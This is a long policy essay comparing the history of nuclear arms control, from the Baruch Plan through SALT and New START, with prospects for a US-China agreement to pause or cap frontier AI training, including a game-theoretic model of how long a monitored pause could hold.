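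Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military uses of AI recognisable without limiting AI itself. Long-range missiles and space rockets began as much the same machine, but became easy to tell apart once the superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and kept launching satellites from above-ground pads. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could make military AI similarly easy to distinguish by requiring it to carry a digital watermark or run on separate hardware. But a watermark identifies only the systems that carry one, so a government could cheat by giving military work to an unmarked civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country can win a decisive advantage by reaching the most powerful AI first, so their cartel is not meant for the danger that MIRI and Plan A describe.

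Private ownership also changes the bargaining. The governments that signed SALT I owned the missiles it limited, whereas companies own most of the leading AI models and the data centres that run them. A government would therefore have to bind its companies by law before it could keep its promise to a rival. The companies would also worry, for commercial reasons, that inspectors might pass their methods to competitors.

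AI companies might still cooperate. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them about $600 million a year in business. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to have similar leverage over AI companies, because governments are major customers and can refuse to buy from those that do not comply.

Civilian ownership can even make inspection safer for the country being inspected. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a visit to a commercial site in a country with a free press reveals less than a visit to a military base in a closed one. This would make inspection easier for the United States to accept than for China. The advantage shrinks as armed forces move their work into commercial data centres, because an inspector counting chips there would be inside a military facility.

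A government that wants to keep inspection possible therefore has a reason to put its military AI in separate buildings. Its rival would then have to accept some uninspected chips, and the two sides would have to agree on how many. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, that number would have to be very small, because 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a little over a day.

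## Why limits followed the nuclear build-up

Nuclear arsenals grew even as the means of checking compliance improved. The United States had about 11 nuclear warheads when the superpowers first discussed controlling the bomb in 1946, and more than 26,000 when they first limited long-range missiles in 1972. American officials had proposed stopping early at least twice, once in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and again in 1952, before anyone had tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb. If either proposal could have succeeded, the build-up was partly a choice, but if both were hopeless, governments may be unable to limit superintelligence until somebody has built it.

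### Who would disarm first

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. The State Department's consultants, who had designed most of the scheme, preferred international ownership to inspection alone. They estimated that a government that seized the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond.

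Baruch added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the people who had drafted the original scheme unanimously opposed penalties as unworkable. Removing the veto was also an awkward demand for Washington, because American officials had insisted on a veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter. They did not want other countries to order American forces into action.

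Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. Both governments said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons and establish some form of international control, but in opposite orders.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority surveys and takes control of the world's uranium | Every country bans atomic weapons and destroys its own within three months |
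| Next | The authority takes over dangerous plants and sets up inspection | Committees study how to share science and check compliance |
| Last | The United States gives up its bombs, at a date it never named | Governments agree on a system of control |
| Who is exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union | The United States |

The American plan would have let foreigners survey Soviet uranium while the United States still had its bombs and all the working plants. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet Union kept its large armies. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, pointed out that the United States had demobilised so fast that the bomb was now its main source of military power. President Truman told Baruch not to throw away "our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

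Compromise was hard because neither side could take back information it had shared. If the agreement collapsed halfway, American planners would still know where the Soviet mines and factories were, and Soviet scientists would still know whatever the Americans had taught them. The negotiators also could not agree on what "destruction" meant, because the Americans wanted to control the nuclear fuel inside a bomb as well as break up the mechanism. Historians at the Department of Energy consider the plan dead by early 1947, although the talks continued until November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

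The order of steps therefore decided the outcome of the negotiations, but a different order might not have helped. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's files. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, but he may have wanted only a better debating position. One of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification.

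The plans of 1946 probably had to fail. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. An American offer to disarm first would have tested Stalin's intentions, but no American president was likely to make one.

The United States and China already own large data centres, so they could open them to inspectors on the same day, an advantage the negotiators of 1946 lacked. But when their officials met in Geneva in 2024, they disagreed about whether to begin with extreme risks or with American chip controls. A pause on training would also let the leading country keep its best models while the other gave up its chance to catch up.

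### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

Dean Acheson, who had overseen the 1946 scheme and was now secretary of state, convened a panel on disarmament in the spring of 1952. The US State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Bush among its members, along with Allen Dulles of the CIA and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The United States was preparing to explode the first full-scale hydrogen device in the Pacific on 1 November. At about 80 tons, the device was far too heavy to be a usable weapon, but a successful test would show that the principle worked.

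The panel wanted to postpone the test and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban all such tests. It reasoned that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a test ban would stop the weapon (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*).

This proposal avoided most of the problems of 1946. Neither country had a hydrogen bomb, so neither would have had to disarm first. The ban would not have required inspectors either, because large explosions can be detected from far away. In September 1949, an American plane flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula had picked up radioactive air from the first Soviet atomic test (*Making the H-Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). If Moscow had refused a ban or broken it, the United States could have gone ahead with its own test.

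The panel found no support in Washington, where Acheson and the military leaders wanted the weapon. Truman wanted a short delay to keep the test out of the presidential election, but his advisers said even that would be too wasteful. The test went ahead on schedule, without anyone having asked the Soviet government for its view.

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent the race. In March 1954 the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry. The Soviet Union did not test its first true hydrogen bomb until twenty months later, in November 1955, which suggests that Washington could safely have waited. The 1952 American test may even have helped the Soviet programme. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) think its fallout may have revealed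 the design's essential secret, strong compression of the fuel before it burned. British scientists learned the same secret from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

Stalin's attitude is the first argument against York. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that he or his scientists hesitated over thermonuclear weapons. They knew from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from American public statements that such weapons might be possible. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device that drew part of its energy from fusion. Soviet designers had begun work on it years before the American test, and negotiators would have had to decide whether a ban covered it.

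But Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test, and his successors were somewhat readier to bargain. A six-month postponement would have put the question to them instead. No one can know how they would have replied, but Washington rejected the idea before Soviet attitudes could matter, so the 1952 failure is poor evidence that rivals cannot agree in advance.

Like the 1952 proposal, a ban on superintelligence would not require either country to give up a system it already had. It would be much harder to monitor, though, because a training run produces no fallout. American AI developers may also have a version of the fallout problem, since each model they release could help Chinese companies that train their own models on its output. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a related warning from Soviet spying on the wartime atomic project, which Hatz reports. Ord expects key ideas to leak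 and rival teams to stay close behind even with security as strict as that project's, so a developer that left safety work until the last moment would have little time to do it.

### Rival explanations for the delay

Historians and AI strategists explain the wait until 1972 in several ways, and each explanation implies a different future for AI.

If Soviet inferiority was the main obstacle to early nuclear limits, China will refuse a binding cap on AI until it has nearly caught up with the United States. Moscow's rejection of Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964 supports this explanation. So does its rejection of the American plan in 1946, which would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb. But Soviet inferiority cannot explain why the United States, which was ahead, turned down the test ban in 1952.

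Good verification was probably necessary for SALT I, but it has never been enough to make a government want a limit. Governments may have been waiting for satellites, in which case an AI agreement could follow soon after engineers find a way to count chips and check training runs without exposing secrets. But the 1952 proposal is a problem for this explanation too, because the sensors it needed already existed.

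Political hostility was severe. While the UN commission was meeting, communist governments took power across eastern Europe, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and the Western powers founded NATO. If hostility caused the delay, an AI agreement will depend more on relations over Taiwan and trade than on developments in AI. But the evidence is mixed, because the superpowers signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and SALT I during the Vietnam War.

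Pressure from soldiers and weapons builders explains 1952 better than the other accounts. It predicts that restraint will become harder as more money and careers depend on AI. There are signs of this in Washington. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised more than $125 million to oppose AI rules. In May 2026 the White House postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, reportedly because its former AI adviser David Sacks objected, and on 2 June Trump signed a weaker version. But the AI industry is less united than this suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July letter that asked for the ability to pace automated research, and it is hard to imagine missile manufacturers doing the same.

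The bleakest explanation is that each side accepted a cap on a weapon once it had as many as it wanted. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers five years before SALT I froze them, and the agreement did not limit multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), which the United States still wanted. If AI followed this pattern, AI powers would cap compute only once more of it brought little advantage, and the cap would leave out whatever mattered next. It would come too late if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive lead.

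This last explanation fits the most cases, including 1952, when the United States did not yet have the hydrogen bomb it wanted. But it can easily become circular, because anyone can say afterwards that a government only gave up what it did not want. It is more useful to ask why governments were willing to do without weapons that neither side had yet deployed.

### Treaties that came before the weapons

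| Treaty | What it banned | Position at the time | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | No nuclear weapons there | Observers may visit any station at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit | None in orbit, though the Soviet Union was testing a missile that flew part of one | No right to inspect satellites |
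| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor more than 12 miles from the coast | None there | Observation by other parties |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Nationwide missile defence | A small Soviet system around Moscow and an American one under construction | Satellites, which could see the large radars |

The first three treaties banned weapons of low military value, and the superpowers had better ways to do the same job. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control than a missile in a silo. A launcher fixed to the sea floor is inferior to a submarine, which can move and hide. Antarctica was too far from either country to be a useful base.

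Limits were easier to agree on when violations were easy to detect, but governments did not always insist on this. The superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty even though nobody could look inside a satellite to see whether it carried a warhead. They could accept the uncertainty because cheating would have gained them so little.

The ABM Treaty is the only one of the four in which governments gave up something potentially decisive. A defence that could stop most of an enemy's missiles would have been very valuable, but in 1972 neither country could build one, and it was cheaper for a rival to add warheads than to build defences against them. The necessary radars also took years to build and were impossible to hide. Governments have therefore given up a weapon in advance when it was worth little, or when it was expensive, worked less well than hoped and was easy to see.

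This is discouraging for a ban on superintelligence. Many of its builders expect it to be the most valuable technology ever made, and it would be much harder to detect than a radar. The comparison would be less discouraging if governments came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because a weapon its owner cannot control has little military use, however powerful it is. The case for a preventive ban depends heavily on persuading governments that loss of control is a real danger, and much less on telling them how powerful the systems would be.

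Narrower bans on AI have better precedents. A government gives up little by keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons if its generals never wanted to delegate that decision. This may be why Biden and Xi could agree on such a limit in 2024 without any means of verification.

### Whether the AI build-up has already happened

Measured by spending and hardware, AI is well into its build-up. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, cites forecasts that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. To earn a 10% return on the higher figure, the companies would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue each year, which Ferguson thinks is ambitious. Some of the forecast investment may not happen. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects in 2025, worth $156 billion.

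Even so, most of the chips are still to come. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys may double every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, companies that spent the same amount each year for five years would buy between 44% and 52% of their total computing power in the last year and less than 6% in the first. A hardware limit agreed early in such a period would block far more new computing power than it would remove.

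Armed forces are also already adopting AI. The Pentagon's Maven system, built by Palantir, combines data from many sources to help commanders find and strike targets. It had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations by May 2025, and possibly close to 50,000 a year later. American forces used it together with Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war against Iran, where the Pentagon reported striking more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated how much AI contributed, but still expects the reports to frighten America's adversaries. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which includes giving leading models to three million military and civilian staff.

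Any agreement limiting AI used to help choose targets would therefore have to restrict systems already in service. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still think the superpowers can avert a race to superintelligence. They point out that superintelligence remains theoretical, and that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes that people associated with the United States largely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But they expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. By 2020, one survey had counted 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

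Ferguson, by contrast, sees two barely controlled races already under way, one between companies and one between superpowers. The two views are partly compatible, because frontier AI, its data centres and several military systems already exist but superintelligence does not. In this respect late 2026 looks more like 1952, when both rivals had atomic bombs but neither had a hydrogen bomb, than like 1946 or 1972.

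The resemblance is incomplete because the United States had to build a special device for the hydrogen test, whereas companies could train a superintelligence in data centres they built to serve customers. Their capacity to train one increases each year as their ordinary business grows. A ban on superintelligence would still be preventive, but the limits on chips and training needed to enforce it would come after much of the industry had been built. This is why MIRI's draft has to set its training limit below the scale at which developers already train.

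### Ferguson's case for talking before parity

Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He accepts that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American cyberattack that it could not match. He fears that Xi might otherwise act first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, and with them the island's chip factories.

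He wants both governments to move to détente through arms control that includes AI. The two countries would use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. He also tells Washington to restrain itself. The United States has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and he thinks it can't afford an uncontrolled arms race.

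When only the United States had nuclear weapons, Stalin was behind and exposed, and he responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. Soviet diplomats did make arms control proposals while their country trailed, as Gromyko did in 1946 and 1962, but those proposals asked the United States to give up most of its advantage. A weaker country has a reason to want protection, but it may trust its own weapons more than an agreement with the stronger side.

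Ferguson partly anticipates this. He thinks Truman showed much more restraint during the American nuclear monopoly than American leaders do now, and he doubts that the Beijing summit in May reassured Xi. His argument is therefore more persuasive as advice to Washington than as a forecast of what Beijing will do. Truman's restraint was also limited, since the American stockpile grew about twentyfold during the monopoly.

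His proposal to stop the spread of Mythos-level models ties an agreement to the abilities of one model, so it could go out of date before negotiators finished it. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and by December the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the leading public models on general tests, though it may be further behind at cyberattacks.

### Whether it takes a crisis

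In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They agreed on the hotline the following June and the test ban in August. Many people conclude that governments need a scare before they accept limits, and some expect an AI accident to provide one.

Two other nuclear shocks did not lead to limits. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people could discuss ideas that would normally have seemed absurd, including world ownership of uranium mines. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* attributes this openness to the new weapon's spectacular power and a general sense of crisis. Yet these ideas did not produce an agreement. The first Soviet test in 1949 alarmed Washington just as much, and within five months Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

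The American test of March 1954 came closest to being an accident. The bomb exploded with nearly twice the predicted force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. After protests around the world, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state considered asking Moscow for a halt to testing. In June the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the idea. Eisenhower reluctantly dropped it, and a test ban took nine more years.

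The Cuban crisis had better results partly because the negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and had narrowed their differences. The danger had also frightened both leaders at the same time, although the Antarctic Treaty had been reached without a comparable scare. But even the Cuban crisis did not slow the build-up. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up in missiles.

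An AI accident would probably resemble the 1954 test more than the Cuban crisis. It would happen first in one country, and that country's rival could treat it as a warning to both or as a welcome setback for a competitor. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 alarmed many people at American AI companies, but it is unclear whether the break-in had anything to do with the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on that September.

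A government might also mistake an accident for an attack, especially if a rival's model had damaged its networks, and the scare could then cause the conflict that an agreement was meant to prevent. If developers lost control of a sufficiently capable system, there might be no opportunity to learn from the mistake. Ferguson expects a confrontation over Taiwan's chip factories sooner than most experts do. It would frighten both leaders, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but they might respond by settling the dispute over Taiwan without limiting AI.

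Years without a disaster can also mislead governments. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have come to act as though nuclear deterrence will never fail, because it has not failed so far. Governments that want to use a future AI crisis to agree on limits would need to negotiate a treaty text beforehand, as the test-ban negotiators had done by 1962. In 1954 Eisenhower had a public outcry and a willing secretary of state, but no draft treaty.

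## How long treaties took and how fast AI moves

Test-ban negotiators could return to old drafts in July 1963 because the explosions they wanted to ban had not changed. But a draft limit on AI might be out of date by the time a crisis made governments want it. This risk depends on how long negotiations take and how far AI advances in the meantime.

### From the opening session to signature

The table counts months from the first formal talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no clear opening session, so its count starts with the first American draft.

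| Treaty | Talks began | Months to signature | Main interruptions, in months | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 57 | About 3 for a new US president, about 4 after Soviet tests resumed in 1961 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | 34 | No long break | 20 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | 30 | No long break | 4 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 79 | About 8 after a new US president reopened the terms | Never in force |
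| INF Treaty | November 1981 | 72 | About 16 after a Soviet walkout | 6 |
| START I | June 1982 | 109 | About 15 after the walkout, about 7 for a new US president | 40 |
| New START | May 2009 | 11 | No long break | 10 |

The median negotiation took 57 months, nearly five years. Interruptions account for only part of this time. Soviet delegates walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and talks did not resume until March 1985. Without that gap, the INF Treaty would still have taken 56 months. START I would have taken 87 months without its two gaps.

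Most of the time spent negotiating SALT II came after the two sides had agreed on its central number. Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400 missiles and bombers a side after 24 months. Carter signed the treaty 55 months later, with the same initial ceiling. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two sides spent much of the interval on cruise missiles and on whether a Soviet bomber called Backfire counted as a strategic weapon. The Office of the Historian recounts that Carter also spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of the earlier packages. In March 1977 his government proposed deeper cuts, Moscow refused, and the negotiators returned to the earlier framework. Six months after the signing, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan led Carter to ask the Senate to postpone debate on the treaty.

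SALT I took 30 months to negotiate, not counting a long preliminary stage. Washington had proposed talks in December 1966, almost three years before they opened, according to *SALT Treaties*. The invasion of Czechoslovakia caused only part of the final delay. On the day Nixon took office in January 1969, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to begin, but Nixon ordered a long policy review and the talks opened ten months later. The two governments then needed 18 months to settle what the agreements would cover and another 12 to write them, based on dates in FAS's history of SALT I.

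Governments have sometimes moved much faster. In July 1963 they finished the test ban in 12 days, after nearly five years of groundwork. New START took 11 months because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection procedures from START I, but they still finished four months after START I expired. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The two governments didn't have to negotiate a text, but they got no right to inspect each other's withdrawals.

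On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Experts first met on the subject in May 2014, almost two years before a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players.

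Those talks take place under the same UN convention as the ban on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can delay all the others. Two governments bargaining alone should be quicker. The 13 years cover only the time before drafting began, so they are comparable to the three years between the American proposal of 1966 and the first SALT session, not to the 30 months of negotiation that followed.

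### What AI does in the meantime

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning. The company said the material could help other developers.

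If AI progresses at twice its earlier pace, it would advance as much during talks as long as those for SALT I as it previously did in 60 months. Across METR's full range, the equivalent would be 39 to 90 months.

A treaty that caps training compute would also leave much of this acceleration untouched, because much of it appears to come from better training methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its training methods. If capability is growing twice as fast and AI research is the cause, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their work must have sped up even more. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report.

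FrontierMath is a public measure of how fast AI is advancing. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and a successor reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

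QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the test changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 12 of its 50 problems and removed seven. But AI models had solved only three problems between them by the launch, at most a tenth of the 31 that needed no change. If negotiators in July 2025 had agreed to begin restrictions at a score of 50%, they might have expected that threshold to last for years, but developers passed it in less time than the SALT I negotiators needed to agree on what to discuss.

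### A cap set at the opening session

Suppose two governments open talks when the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute, and they take 30 months to reach an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for SALT I. If compute doubles every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, it will double five times during the talks, and the largest run will use 32 units by the time they sign.

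If the draft still caps runs at 1 unit at signature, the companies will have to cut their largest runs by 97%. A cap of 8 units would have looked very loose when the talks opened, but the companies would pass it after 18 months and have to cut their largest runs by three-quarters at signature. If the negotiators kept raising the cap to match what the companies were doing, they would sign a cap of 32 units, which would allow all the growth that occurred during the talks.

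The SALT I negotiators had a milder form of this problem. The Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based missiles to about 1,500 during the talks, and the agreement let it keep them. At the growth rate in the example, it would have had 32,000 missiles by the end of the talks.

Better methods would weaken a cap even if it stayed at 1 unit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement in methods each year. At that rate, after 30 months of talks, a 1-unit run would produce a model that would have needed about 16 units when the talks opened. If methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra's reasoning suggests for Anthropic, the same 16-fold gain would take 12 months.

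Governments could stop the growth before they negotiate. The superpowers suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while their diplomats talked, without a treaty or inspectors. The suspension lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, almost two years before there was a treaty. Plan A similarly pauses new training runs before the long negotiation. The leading country would give up something valuable before knowing what it would get in return, and chips would keep accumulating during the pause.

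### How long a pause could hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how those accumulating chips affect an agreement. In the analysis, a leader and a follower are racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get there from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering.

The follower starts six months behind. It does its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and it also learns from what the leader has already done. This learning, called diffusion, closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

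This dependence helps a leader that stops. If we assume for simplicity that research speed is constant, a follower catches a halted leader in ln(1 + dG/a) ÷ d months, where G is the initial gap, a is the follower's monthly gain from its own research, and d is the share of the remaining gap it copies each month. Suppose the gap is 30 points, and the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and copies 13% of the remaining gap each month. At first it gains about 5 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But it has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs about twelve.

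Now suppose the two countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The visible gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling. If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day, it passes the halted leader after 12 months. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time, which Gan calls the response window.

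Whether the pause holds depends on what each government expects to gain from it. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full control of the technology an additional 4, multiplies the total by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and subtracts the cost of research.

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
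| It cheats and its rival does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats falls back to 1.0 if it is caught in time and gets 3.2 if it isn't. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, where its expected value is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

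If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching a cheat within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The pause needs that chance to be at least 32%, so m times w must be at least 0.383. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, so the pause cannot hold once the response window is shorter than 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months.

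| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore worth more to both countries. With cheaper monitoring, neither country would have a reason to leave at month 31.8. The model no longer applies by then, because the pause has only about four months left and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could overtake it.

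These inputs are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. Gan had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and also assumed the monitoring cost and the growth of compute. Other inputs can change the results a great deal. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race would at first be so dangerous that the leader would not restart it even after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4.

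The standard for deterrence is also lower than many politicians would accept, because a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a secret programme within the first 12-month window would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

A pause on research gets harder to police as long as compute keeps growing, a conclusion that depends less on Gan's numbers. An agreement that also limited new chips, as Plan A would, should last longer.

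### Why closer rivals have less time

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. It would no longer depend on copying, so its progress would not slow as the gap closed. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's basic price the two countries would never agree to pause. If they were also equal in capability, a secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. A pause could then hold only if a small lead was worth little. The pause would last 12.4 months if building a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed research, but would never start if building one took six.

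In Gan's model, parity makes a deal harder to keep, contrary to the usual lesson from nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was behind and accepted one after it had caught up, so parity seems to have made a deal easier to reach. Both could be true, because parity could make governments more willing to sign while giving them less time to respond to cheating. Equal nuclear rivals did not have to discover cheating within a few months, because a few hundred hidden launchers would not have let either superpower destroy the other's submarines.

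A more equal split of expected control does help the pause last in the model. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating and the pause would hold for only 2.9 months. If the leader could expect 45%, the pause would hold for 25.7 months. An agreement therefore lasts longest when the follower is slow to catch up but can still expect a good share of the benefits.

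That combination is difficult to arrange. Washington could slow the follower down, and Gan's results suggest that tighter security would do this better than chip controls. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. But Beijing would probably regard either measure as an attempt to reduce its share. The United States' present lead gives it more time to respond than it would have against an equal, but that lead is much larger in compute than in model capability, where China is already close.

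### Agreements that can change

The SALT negotiators knew that weapons would change during the life of a treaty, and they dealt with this partly by making some commitments short-term. The 1972 freeze on launchers was a five-year interim agreement. SALT II had three parts. The main treaty would have run to the end of 1985. A protocol ending in 1981 banned deploying mobile land-based missiles and some cruise missiles, weapons on which the two sides had not reached a lasting agreement. A joint statement listed goals for the next round of talks.

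An AI agreement could use the same structure. A duty to declare data centres might last ten years, because buildings change slowly, while the limit on training runs might last one year.

SALT II also suggests a way around slow ratification. The treaty never entered into force, but each government said it would observe it as long as the other did, and the United States kept that policy until May 1986. An AI agreement could likewise take effect as a political promise on the day it is signed. Such a promise is easy to withdraw, however, and from 1984 Reagan accused Moscow of breaking its promise to observe SALT II.

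Short terms create a different risk, because keeping the limits requires a new agreement at each expiry, whether or not the timing is good. New START expired with no replacement. Finke adds that companies expecting an AI agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, so the restrictions might have to cover those preparations too.

A treaty could also lower its threshold over time, as SALT II would have done by cutting its overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 on a fixed date. If training methods improve threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three to keep the best permitted model equally capable. But a fixed schedule relies on a forecast of research progress, and METR's finding suggests that its rate can double within a couple of years, so someone would have to measure progress and revise the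 limit.

For missiles, the closest thing to such a body was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the 1972 agreements created. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* describes it as a forum where the two sides could clear up doubts about compliance directly. Delegates could discuss an ambiguous photograph or a procedure for dismantling silos without a summit. Under SALT II, the commission would also have updated an agreed count of each side's weapons at every session.

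The commission could not have set a new ceiling by itself, because its American members worked from instructions the president approved. It was also supposed to meet at least twice a year. At Gan's growth rate, compute would double between meetings. An AI commission would need to meet far more often. It would also need authority to adjust thresholds within a range the governments had already accepted, because otherwise every adjustment would become a new negotiation.

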